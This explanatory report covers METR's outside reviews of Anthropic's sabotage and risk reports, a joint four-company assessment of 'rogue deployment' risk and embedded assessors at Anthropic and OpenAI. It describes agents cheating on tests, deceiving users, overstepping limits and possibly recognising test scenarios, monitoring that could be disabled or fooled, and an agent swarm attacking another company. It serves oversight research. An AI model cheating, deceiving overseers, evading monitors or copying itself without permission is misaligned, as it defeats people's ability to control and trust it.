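Anthropic changed the report in response to many of METR's comments. An earlier draft of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the published version listed three significant and nine minor, a few of them new. METR thought the redactions, which were small and mostly covered technical details of training, struck a reasonable balance. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic added a summary of what it had removed about the differences between models. Anthropic had the right to check the review before publication and made no changes to it.

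### Claude Opus 4.6

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write sabotage reports for its future frontier models, which it expected to come close to its threshold for autonomous AI research, according to NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*. Anthropic published the first, for Opus 4.6, on 11 February 2026, and again concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible.

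For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic supplied five passages missing from the report's public version, a draft internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR agreed with the report's conclusion but had two major objections to the argument for it.

METR's first objection was that Anthropic's alignment tests relied heavily on artificial scenarios, and that Anthropic had not examined in depth whether the model recognised them as artificial and behaved better as a result. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed, and suspected there was more. In its time-horizon tests, METR had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5, although it had not looked for cheating in exactly the same way for both models. Anthropic claimed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide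 bad goals from the assessment, but METR gave its view of that claim as "uncertain".

METR's other major objection was that Anthropic had not shown the limits of the model's abilities. The company's main evidence was a survey of 16 employees, and METR doubted that such a survey would reliably catch a dangerous new ability. METR wanted Anthropic to state which tasks a model would need to perform to carry out sabotage, so that someone could test whether Opus 4.6 could do them.

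In one private exchange, Anthropic told METR that an experiment testing how well the model could secretly complete a suspicious side task used a flawed method and had probably overstated the model's skill. This made METR slightly less worried about that skill but slightly more worried about undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

Anthropic revised the report after seeing a draft of the review. METR (2026) then reviewed the new version and dropped two significant and six minor issues, including its request for testable statements about the abilities needed for sabotage. METR published both reviews, so readers can compare them and see which objections the company answered.

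Anthropic could veto publication of this review. METR was free to say throughout that the review was under way, so the public would have noticed if it never appeared. This gave Anthropic a reason not to use the veto, but if it had, readers would not have learned what METR found. METR says it wants future agreements to allow only redactions. In this review, METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about how Anthropic had changed its training.

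### The February 2026 risk report

Anthropic also began to write risk reports that each covered several dangers. METR reviewed the first report's section on automated research and development, the danger that AI could take over research and advance science or AI itself too fast for people to manage. Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field.

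Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests for autonomy, so they could no longer show that it fell short. The company relied mainly on the same survey of 16 employees. It gave METR a confidential supplement with the survey questions, details of the follow-up, an internal review and some results from its monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up research.

The crucial question was whether, with modest improvements to its tools, Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that the most sceptical answer an employee could choose was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, they would all have ticked "unlikely", and Anthropic could have reported that none of them thought the model met the threshold. They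 would have given the same answer if they had all put the chance at 1%, so the survey could not show that the risk was very low.

The wording may also have influenced the answers. One table asked about abilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. Even so, three employees said at first that the model could probably replace a researcher, and two thought it already could. Anthropic contacted those five and afterwards reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR had no reason to think the company had applied strong pressure, but following up on the worrying answers alone can only make a result more reassuring.

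METR's questions also revealed that one of the five had never directly answered. Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. METR (2026) treated this as a significant issue in its original review but removed it from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the public report.

A larger problem was that Anthropic's evidence, even if sound, could rule out only full automation. Progress could still become dangerously fast if AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction of research.

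METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it judged the report's evidence inadequate and would probably have disagreed on that evidence alone. It agreed because of its own tests and because the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. METR had relied on a similar record of public use when it reviewed the sabotage report. An assessor has no such record for a model that only the company's staff can use.

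METR started the review in March and published it in May, but neither the report nor the review applied to the more capable Mythos Preview. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later wrote that the company first had models of that class in February, in a reply that Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. METR's verdict therefore didn't cover the most capable models Anthropic already had when the review began.

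METR did not review the report's two sections on chemical and biological weapons, fields in which it says it lacks the relevant expertise.

### The August 2026 risk report

Anthropic's next risk report was 186 pages long and covered February to July 2026. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post for security specialists, the company raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It kept its estimate of the risk from automated research at "low", but with noticeably less confidence. It also disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier, an automatic filter for dangerous content, and revised its earlier view of chemical and biological risk as a result.

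Anthropic's own staff had not noticed the gap at first, and an outsider would have struggled to find it by reading an argument written by people who didn't know about it. The year before, METR's question about the chain of thought had uncovered a problem, but only because it led Anthropic to check.

METR reviewed two sections of the report. It published its review of the misalignment section on 20 October. According to Mowshowitz, METR doubted the methodology but agreed that the risk was low. On 5 November, METR published its review of the section on automated research, in which it doubted whether Anthropic's models were still below the early warning threshold.

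Anthropic had defined that threshold as the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one, as Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. In August the company said it did not believe its models had reached this point and invited METR to investigate. METR spent 11 weeks investigating and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on the same day as the section review.

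In the investigation, METR made its own estimate instead of only checking Anthropic's. It received scores for unreleased models, records of training efficiency and data on how much staff used AI, and it held about 15 interviews. Mowshowitz quotes the main finding that, as of October, Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, and it attributed most of the speed-up to the company's use of AI.

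Some of the evidence again came from employees, through informal polls and interviews. Those using the most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR described such reports as challenging to interpret. It had criticised the February survey partly because people are bad at judging how AI affects their own work. METR also had separate evidence from the model scores, which had been rising at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate.

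Readers could check much less of this review than of the 2025 one. METR's full report was about 100 pages long, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Mowshowitz notes that METR could respond by stating what access it had received, that Anthropic had made redactions, and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that explaining exactly what drove the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and help other companies go faster, making the danger worse.

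His second reason is serious, because a detailed account of how to accelerate AI research could be harmful. But it applies most strongly when the findings are most alarming, which is also when the public most needs to check them.

### What Anthropic has promised to submit

Anthropic's policy requires it to submit very little for outside review. Under version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which accompanied the February risk report, Anthropic plans to publish a risk report every three to six months. According to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company says only that it will "work towards a practice of" seeking comprehensive and public outside reviews. He regards the policy as a plan that the company can change at any time.

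The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of Anthropic's board, can request an outside review. It had not requested one for the August report when Mowshowitz wrote *Anthropic Risk Report*, and he urged it to do so next time. METR later reviewed both sections of the August report, but wording as loose as "work towards" would have allowed Anthropic to publish without those reviews.

METR did a more limited review for OpenAI in 2025. It gave recommendations on the safety experiments for gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights anyone can download, and in October it published a summary of its recommendations along with OpenAI's follow-up. METR reviewed the method used to produce evidence, whereas Anthropic asked for a judgement on a complete argument. Advice on method is especially useful for models like gpt-oss, because a developer can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.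 But even if the experiments were well designed, readers still have to decide whether the results show that the model is safe enough.

### Who frames the question

The main objection to this kind of review is that the developer chooses the dangers, the models and the exact claim to be reviewed. A reviewer may correctly agree with every sentence of a report that omits a worse danger. The February report covered full automation but included too little about partial automation, and it left out Mythos Preview. Mowshowitz finds it odd that Anthropic did not treat cyberattacks as one of the core threats in the August report.

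A defender of the method can reply that a written argument exposes more than a test score. If a developer publishes only a score of 40% on a test of research ability, outsiders can't tell why 40% is safe or whether the developer would have said the same about 60%. Because Anthropic wrote out its reasoning, METR could see that the case depended on 16 employees and on a questionable step from "not fully automated" to "low risk". METR then publicly criticised this framing, and its later investigation measured the acceleration that Anthropic had neglected in its February argument.

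This reply works only if the developer says what would prove it wrong. METR asked Anthropic in 2025 to spell out which evidence was critical to its conclusion, and in 2026 METR complained that the company still had not said how much misbehaviour would count against its claims about the model's goals. The reply also works only if the reviewer can get evidence from elsewhere. METR could reject the survey and still reach a verdict on Opus 4.6 because it had tested the model itself. After the pilot, METR said that outsiders should also make their own assessments, which might start from different threat models than the developer's.

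## METR's joint assessment of four developers

In its reviews of Anthropic's reports, METR responded to arguments the company had framed. In February 2026 METR began a pilot in which it chose the question itself and put it to four companies at once. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their strongest internal models and to private information about how their staff used them. METR published its findings on 19 May in the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

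The plan dates from at least the previous autumn. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) proposes regular assessments of each company's risk of losing control of its AI, which METR would combine into public reports on the whole industry. The idea grew out of METR's test of GPT-5 that August, when METR also considered the danger from near-future models.

### The procedure

METR first negotiated agreements with the companies, with advice from the law firm Neal & Leroy. The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March. METR sent each company a questionnaire about what its best models could do, how staff used and monitored AI inside the company, and the pace of progress. Each company also gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw chain of thought, so METR could run its own tests.

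METR then wrote a private report for each company. The company reviewed its non-public information and decided what METR could disclose. It could have a fact removed or let METR publish it without naming the company.

METR wrote the public report, which runs to more than 300 pages, using the approved material, its own tests and public sources. It sent the four companies a near-final draft one week before the planned publication date. The companies had no right to block the report, and METR described the draft as a notice, not a request for approval. It did make minor edits for accuracy and add some information in response to comments.

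METR lacked this freedom in earlier work and did not always have it afterwards. OpenAI could still block parts of the GPT-5.6 Sol report in June. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could veto their October review or redact any part of it, though it redacted nothing. METR had agreed to that review before Anthropic announced new arrangements for outside evaluators, and METR expected different terms in future.

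### Means, motive and opportunity

METR examined whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", which it defines as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It organised the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. Means are the harmful actions agents can take, motive is whether they might attempt them, and opportunity is whether an attempt could succeed despite the company's safeguards. Agents need all three, so a company could in principle keep the risk low by ensuring that one was missing.

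To judge whether agents had the means for a rogue deployment, METR used six benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), four of them its own, and eight open-ended challenges that ranged from hacking METR's infrastructure to working out how to imitate sunlight. In one benchmark, MirrorCode, which METR built with the research group Epoch AI, an agent has to recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) states that agents could complete tasks of this kind that would take people weeks. Agents did best where progress was easy to check, as in rebuilding software or finding security flaws. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent, the skills they would need once somebody noticed a rogue deployment.

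The evidence on motive came mostly from real incidents. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, from the newsletter Secure AI Now, says the report covers 44 of them. METR took them from system cards and other public reports, private disclosures by the companies, and cheating in its own tests. It plotted each incident by how far the agent had knowingly gone beyond what the user wanted and how much the agent had done to avoid detection. Breaking out of a sealed test environment would rank high on the first scale, and lying to the user or erasing evidence would rank high on the second.

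METR found that agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits, sometimes egregiously, to finish the work or appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. The evidence of motive therefore comes largely from agents that cut corners to complete a task, and concluding that an agent would set up and protect a hidden operation requires a further inference. Staged demonstrations of misalignment might have made that inference look stronger, but METR gave them little weight, consistent with its criticism of the artificial scenarios in Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.6.

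On opportunity, METR found that the companies' monitoring caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality, and that an attacker could disable or fool it.

Some of the evidence on this point was the companies' own statements. For example, the companies told METR that they had not intentionally trained their models' written reasoning to look legible. In 2025, Anthropic had given METR a related assurance about Opus 4, which it had to correct when METR asked for details. Even if the companies described their intentions truthfully, training could have had this effect by accident.

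METR concluded that the companies' internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, such as a few unauthorised copies of themselves running on company machines, but lacked the means to make such deployments highly robust. The agents could not have hidden a deployment of significant scale from an active company investigation, or kept one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

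This conclusion concerns what agents could have done and is not a finding that any of them did it. It doesn't cover misuse by people, such as a criminal asking a model for help with a weapon. It applies only to February and March 2026, and METR expected the plausible robustness of rogue deployments to increase substantially within months.

### Assessing a company over a period

METR chose a fixed period and asked each company about the models it was using internally during that time, whether or not it meant to sell them. A pre-release test, by contrast, starts when a developer has a model to launch.

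An assessor who asks all the companies about the same weeks can describe the state of the industry, which is hard to do from tests run months apart. The assessor can also ask about practices that aren't specific to one model, such as who reads the monitoring alerts. And because the assessment isn't tied to a launch, the work doesn't have to fit into the last few days before one. METR thinks periodic assessment of companies is much more promising for misalignment risk than the usual assessment of one model at release.

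But a company could give its staff a much stronger model the day after a fixed assessment period ends, and no one outside the company would assess it until the next round. METR published two months after its window closed, by which time the companies may have moved on to other models. An assessor can reduce this problem by reporting more often. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research group GovAI, recommends continuous assessment of developers' internal use, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. METR's plan for a second round in late 2026 would have left a gap of more than six months.

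### The right to leave unseen

METR states that it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability. The most important weakness is that a company could withdraw for any reason until it approved some of its private information for the public report, and METR would not reveal that the company had taken part. The private report came before that approval, so a company could read what METR had found about it and then leave.

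Suppose six developers join an assessment like this one. METR finds that at two of them, staff could not shut down a determined rogue deployment. Both companies read their private reports and withdraw. METR publishes a report on the other four and correctly concludes that agents at the participating companies could not have made a rogue deployment highly robust. METR could publish exactly the same report if only those four developers had ever joined and none had the weakness.

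In both cases, a reader can infer that the conclusion applies to the four named companies and that all four saw METR's findings and agreed to stay, but not that the four are typical. In the first case, a reader who treated them as a sample of the industry would think that no developer had the weakness, when a third did. The reader also can't hold a company's absence against it without knowing whether it left after a bad result, refused at the start or was never invited.

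A hidden withdrawal could undermine METR's reassuring finding, that agents couldn't make a rogue deployment highly robust, because the companies with the worst results have the most reason to withdraw. The finding that agents at four companies could plausibly start a rogue deployment would remain alarming however many other companies had dropped out.

METR has not said that any company left. It lists Amazon, along with the four participants, among the companies it has worked with to pilot risk assessments, but this may well refer to a different project, and it would be unfair to treat it as a sign that Amazon withdrew. Because the contract allowed companies to leave without public notice, though, readers cannot tell whether any did.

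The exit clause also gave companies back some of the control they lost when they gave up the veto. A participant couldn't stop the report, but it could stop METR from publishing anything private about that participant. In the Opus 4.6 review, by contrast, Anthropic had a veto but could not have used it unnoticed. If an assessor announced the participants at the start and refused them a veto, no company could block the report or leave unnoticed, although some might then decline to join.

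METR offered the exit clause partly because its work depends on good relationships with companies. It had no established template, and the companies were agreeing to more scrutiny than before without knowing how it would turn out. Without the clause, the four competitors might not have taken part. These are reasonable grounds for including it in a pilot, but they become weaker once the companies have seen how the process works.

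### Redactions and omissions

METR opens its summary with a redaction summary statement, which says that none of the companies had further redacted information important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. Such a statement lets readers distinguish a company that removed trade secrets of little relevance from one that removed the reasons for the verdict.

METR noted a redaction, however, only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it calls a subjective judgement. Companies removed a number of interesting details that supported METR's main claims, and METR neither qualified its statement nor mentioned these removals elsewhere. If a company removed the two most vivid of six examples of agents deceiving staff, for instance, METR could honestly say that its conclusion was unchanged, even though a reader might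 have been more worried after seeing all six.

The statement is still useful because METR has shown that it will disclose heavy redactions. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by disclosing Anthropic's, and it includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. The joint report has no such table for its smaller redactions.

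In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, explains why the missing details matter. Cotra wants outside scientists to be able to form their own view on difficult scientific questions. Published evidence would also let companies copy each other's safety methods and let outsiders judge which evaluators are competent. Cotra thinks companies' claims about loss of control are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove cleanly, so third parties should concentrate on producing evidence. The joint assessment largely did this, and its hundreds of pages give readers far more to examine and dispute than a short verdict would. However, readers still have to rely on METR's judgement about which redactions to mention.

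METR also says that its relationships with the companies affected smaller decisions as the work went on. It set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions, and it sometimes left out an unflattering claim because it was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the assessment. A careful editor might cut such claims anyway, but METR describes no similar practice for flattering ones. If it applied this test only to criticism, the companies would look somewhat better than the evidence warranted.

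Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that some critics doubt METR can act as a check on Anthropic while it relies on the company's cooperation, and that access for such groups remains at the companies' discretion. METR supports part of this criticism by admitting that the relationship shaped the terms and some of the wording. But it stands by all its claims and conclusions, and the report's main finding was inconvenient for the four companies.

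METR chose not to invite comparisons between the companies on either ability or safety. This probably made rivals more willing to share private incidents, but the report would give little help to a government deciding where to send inspectors first or a customer choosing between suppliers. A company with poor safeguards could also say it took part in the same assessment as a company with good ones.

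In its June progress report to supporters, METR calls the project the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic AI risk to date. It adds that the depth of access let it state a limit on the risk without the caveats that earlier projects had needed. The claim about access is fair, because METR had much better access than in a normal pre-release test. But the report doesn't mention the silent exit, which is the main reason for caution.

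### The planned second round

METR tentatively planned to run a similar process in late 2026. By 5 December it had not published a second joint report or announced that a new round was under way. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists two completed exercises, the pilot and one from August to October 2026. The dates of the later exercise match those of METR's investigation of research acceleration at Anthropic, which covered only that company.

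A second joint round could have begun privately. The pilot's report appeared two months after its assessment window closed, so a round that started in November would probably not have produced a report yet. METR has proposed that developers work with it on three questions: whether training may be hiding worse misalignment than internal incidents reveal, whether their agents could get away with serious harm, and how much AI is speeding up their research. The first two largely match what the pilot assessed as motive and opportunity. The third goes beyond the pilot's question about rogue deployments, and METR has published a full investigation of that question at only one of the four companies.

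## METR staff inside Anthropic

METR's joint assessment covered one month, and METR planned no other round before late 2026. In September Anthropic promised to let assessors stay permanently. An embedded assessor works inside the developer with access to some or most of what staff can see, and can investigate a suspicion without waiting for a launch or a new questionnaire.

METR had already tried a short version of this. It reported in March 2026 that one of its employees had spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities. A questionnaire probably wouldn't have revealed them, because Anthropic couldn't have reported vulnerabilities it didn't know about.

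### Amodei's pledge

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies should improve their models more slowly, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because, in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being told to. He wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on limits, and governments to seek agreement with authoritarian states. Both steps depend on others, but Anthropic could admit outside assessors on its own, and it committed to do so immediately. Amodei called this the key step because nobody can trust a promise to slow down without a way to check it.

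He wanted the assessors to verify that the company kept its safety commitments, to report incidents, and to help judge the training process as well as the finished models. Access to training could help them tell whether a model had really improved or had only learned to hide problems. METR could not tell which was the case in its test of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that assessors would get a desk, a badge, company computers and permissions similar to those of Anthropic's internal risk teams. They could speak to employees directly and publish without editorial control. Anthropic could remove sensitive information but could not remove a finding for being unfavourable.

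Amodei also conceded that, although Anthropic's reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). METR had run into the same problem when it reviewed those reports.

### Faculty and its parent company

Later in September Anthropic announced that its first embedded evaluator would be Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. The two companies had not yet settled what Faculty could see or how it would report. According to a Reuters story carried by CNA, the planned work includes testing models, attacking their safeguards and checking whether the models behave as intended.

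Faculty's parent, Accenture, has a commercial interest in Anthropic's success. In December 2025 Accenture and Anthropic announced a multi-year partnership to bring Claude to large businesses, and Accenture said it would train about 30,000 of its staff to use the model. A damaging report from Faculty could therefore make it harder for Accenture to sell its services. That doesn't show that Faculty would soften a report, but METR and SecureBio, as nonprofits, have no parent company with such an interest. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report.

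### The dispute over publication

Amodei had promised assessors freedom from editorial control, and OpenAI had made a matching pledge, saying they should have "editorial independence". But in private negotiations as late as 5 October, both companies wanted strict control over what embedded assessors could publish, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, The Indian Express). By 8 October, Anthropic had apparently softened its position in talks with some evaluators.

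The companies feared that published findings would reveal trade secrets and that assessors would take what they learned to rivals. The negotiators discussed having company employees watch the embedded teams at work and keeping an evaluator embedded at one company out of the others while the placement lasted.

The fear of leaks has some basis. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its public infrastructure, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. But control over publication does little to stop an assessor from passing secrets to a rival, since the assessor could do so privately. It does guard against accidental disclosure in a report, but a narrow right to redact can do the same.

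The proposed precautions suit the danger better, but they would make the assessment worse. Staff may speak less frankly to an assessor when a colleague is listening. If a ban on working at two companies applied to whole organisations, it would also have prevented METR from repeating its joint assessment with embedded teams.

Anthropic replied that Reuters' description did not fit all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and choice of what to publish. With new firms, it said, it kept the right to comment on reports and approve them while the firms learned how its models operate. Newcomers make mistakes that Anthropic's staff can correct, which is a reasonable argument for comments but a weaker one for approval, because approval also lets the company stop a report that contains no mistakes.

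OpenAI said it did not seek approval over the full text of reports. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. Reuters also saw an existing contract under which an evaluator could not publish confidential information without the company's consent. The more broadly such a contract defines "confidential", the less the evaluator is free to publish.

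A publication clause does not remove the pressure evaluators face over access. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, said evaluators know that their privileged access "comes at a cost", and that without common standards the companies can decide who keeps it.

### METR's proposal

On 14 October METR published *A proposal for better informing the public*, which deals with loss of control, the danger that AI systems act against people's wishes and people can't reliably stop them. METR asked developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication of assessments, and to be open about redactions and limits on access.

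METR also described its ideal access for experiments on unreleased models. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), assessors would be able to use a company's code and computing infrastructure, including the training code and the simulated environments, much as an employee studying the same questions would. With that access, an assessor could change one part of the training, rerun it and see whether the model behaves differently. An assessor with only documents and finished models has to accept the company's explanation of how a behaviour arose.

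### What Anthropic agreed to

Anthropic announced its agreement with METR the next day. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. That should make informal conversations easier, but it protects staff less than a guarantee that managers won't learn who said what.

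Customer data, legally privileged material and the models' architecture (the design of their neural networks) remain restricted, but Reuters' two articles on the announcement differ on how. According to the first, CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, Anthropic may redact information in these areas from METR's reports, and only certain details of the architecture are restricted. According to the longer version, METR has no access to any of the three areas.

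The difference between withholding information from METR and only barring METR from publishing it matters most for architecture. A network's design affects how much a model can work out internally without writing its reasoning down, and therefore how far anyone can rely on monitoring its chain of thought. If METR may see the design but not publish it, METR can still take it into account and tell readers that it did. Otherwise, METR has to rely on Anthropic's word.

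Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can dispute in public as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information. For example, if METR found that Anthropic staff had used a new model for five weeks before anyone ran a required safety test, Anthropic might remove a sentence about the model's design, but it could not remove the finding about the delay. If it tried, METR could tell readers that Anthropic had cut something important without justification.

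METR is therefore in a stronger position than it was in October, when Anthropic could have vetoed its review of the company's August risk report. It would also be hard for Anthropic to leave the arrangement unnoticed after announcing METR's presence, a safeguard the joint assessment lacked.

### Three tiers of assessor

METR's terms apply only to METR. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and CNA's account gives the main terms of each:

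| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Named assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| 2 | More information | Without approval, subject to redactions the assessor can dispute publicly | None |
| 3 | Close to an employee's | Similar to tier 2 | METR |

Anthropic described its partnerships with organizations other than METR as early, with more limited access and publication rights, so these limits presumably apply to Faculty. Anthropic was also in talks with Hugging Face.

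SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report, a subject METR leaves to others because it lacks the expertise. Anthropic had revised its view of that risk after finding an eleven-month gap in one of its filters. SecureBio needs Anthropic's permission to publish its judgement, even though the company has admitted a serious failure in this area. SecureBio's own rules forbid a company to remove a result for being unflattering, but Anthropic could still prevent publication by withholding approval. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review.

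### How far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research

METR's list of publications, which runs to 5 November, includes no report from the six embedded employees. METR's study of research acceleration, which ran from 12 August to 29 October, is the fullest example of what it can learn inside Anthropic. ETV Bharat reported that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said this work began well before the embedding and was separate from it.

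METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration came from AI, and whether something would soon slow it down. The extracts that Mowshowitz reproduces show that METR saw a much wider range of evidence than in earlier reviews. It saw how efficiently the company used computing power at each stage of training, how much it spent on running AI agents, and which employees it credited with particular advances. It also saw counts of code changes and internal documents about research that models had done on their own. Two of the Anthropic researchers who knew the subject best met METR often. The company withheld a few items it considered too sensitive, and the interviews excluded certain topics.

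The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the score rose before and after October 2025:

acceleration = (points gained per year since October 2025) / (points gained per year before)

METR estimated the acceleration at 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, a score that had been rising by 10 points a year would rise by 19. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's estimate was higher because it included newer models that the company had not released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The Indian Express reported that Anthropic had finished training three such models between July and October.

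The result depends heavily on the earlier rate, and METR acknowledged that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. In the example above, if the normal pace had been 13 points a year, the acceleration would fall from 1.9 to about 1.5. The index also favours tasks with easily checked answers, on which models may be improving faster than on other work. However, some growth rates had recently risen further, and the index had sometimes understated how much models had improved in practice.

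METR was confident that faster growth in training compute could not explain the acceleration, because Anthropic had not been increasing its compute at a faster rate than before. METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, and stressed that this number was very uncertain. On a simple reading, if Anthropic was moving at twice its old speed, it would have been moving at about 1.2 times its old speed without AI. The models worked mainly as assistants, and METR understood that they could not yet make the most important contributions to training by themselves.

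In informal polls, employees reported a twelvefold productivity gain, much higher than METR's estimate and double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because people had put little effort into their answers and partly because speeding up employees doesn't speed up the whole company to the same degree. For example, if half the time needed to develop a model goes on staff work and half on training runs that nobody can shorten, doing the staff work 12 times as fast would make development only about 1.8 times as fast. The polls and METR's estimate could therefore both be roughly right.

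METR found no convincing evidence that a shortage of data, computing power or new ideas would stop progress within 12 months. But it had little confidence in this conclusion, and its view of the possible obstacles changed several times as more information arrived. According to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of the report, the evidence allowed several plausible readings, and METR's team disagreed about them.

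The study still changed what was publicly known, because METR said that Anthropic's August risk report had, overall, understated the acceleration under way. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that their expectations shaped the finding.

Anthropic could remove anything non-public from this study, and it removed a lot. The embedded team's narrower terms might have preserved more of the evidence, depending on how Anthropic applies them. Figures on training efficiency could help a rival a great deal without revealing a model's architecture, customer data or legal advice. If Anthropic removes similar figures from an embedded report, METR can object publicly, and readers will learn whether "narrowly defined" limits the company in practice.

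### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compares the arrangement with banking, where regulators station examiners permanently inside the largest banks. The comparison holds for daily work, since examiners and embedded assessors can both watch staff make decisions and return to a question when the first answer seems wrong.

METR entered Anthropic at the company's invitation, whereas bank examiners have legal authority. In the United States, examiners of national banks can inspect all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. Their agency can order a bank to stop an unsafe practice, fine it or remove its executives. A bank can't choose a friendlier examiner or end the examination. If METR found Anthropic staff using a dangerous model without proper safeguards, it could tell the public but could not order them to stop.

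Unlike bank examiners, METR can publish what it finds at Anthropic. American regulators generally keep examination findings about individual banks confidential, but they can still act on them. METR can exert pressure only by publishing or threatening to publish, so a redaction that would hardly matter to an examiner could leave METR with no influence.

The teams also differ in size. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs welcomed the agreement but said that six people cannot audit a frontier developer. Large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, rotating staff and decades of established procedure. Krell expects METR's team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents, which would leave some things unreviewed. METR can reduce the harm by stating what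 it did not examine. It may also be able to afford more people, having raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to mid-August, but Anthropic would have to give them access.

Legislation could give evaluators some of the powers they lack. Amodei wants governments to require other frontier companies to match Anthropic's pledge, and in a second essay he listed embedded evaluators with employee-like access as one of five elements of effective AI legislation. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz calls the original commitment excellent but thinks companies have not delivered the full access it promised, because they have intellectual property to hide. Congress, unlike METR, can already compel a company to produce documents, and Mowshowitz has urged it to subpoena Anthropic for the unredacted report on acceleration.

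## OpenAI's incident investigation, dismissals and four assessors

On 12 September, the day Amodei promised to let assessors into Anthropic, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same. Over the summer, OpenAI had already let three outside researchers study an incident in which its agents attacked another company. Around the start of October it dismissed three safety employees, including the researchers' main technical contact. In November it signed agreements with four assessors.

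### The Hugging Face incident

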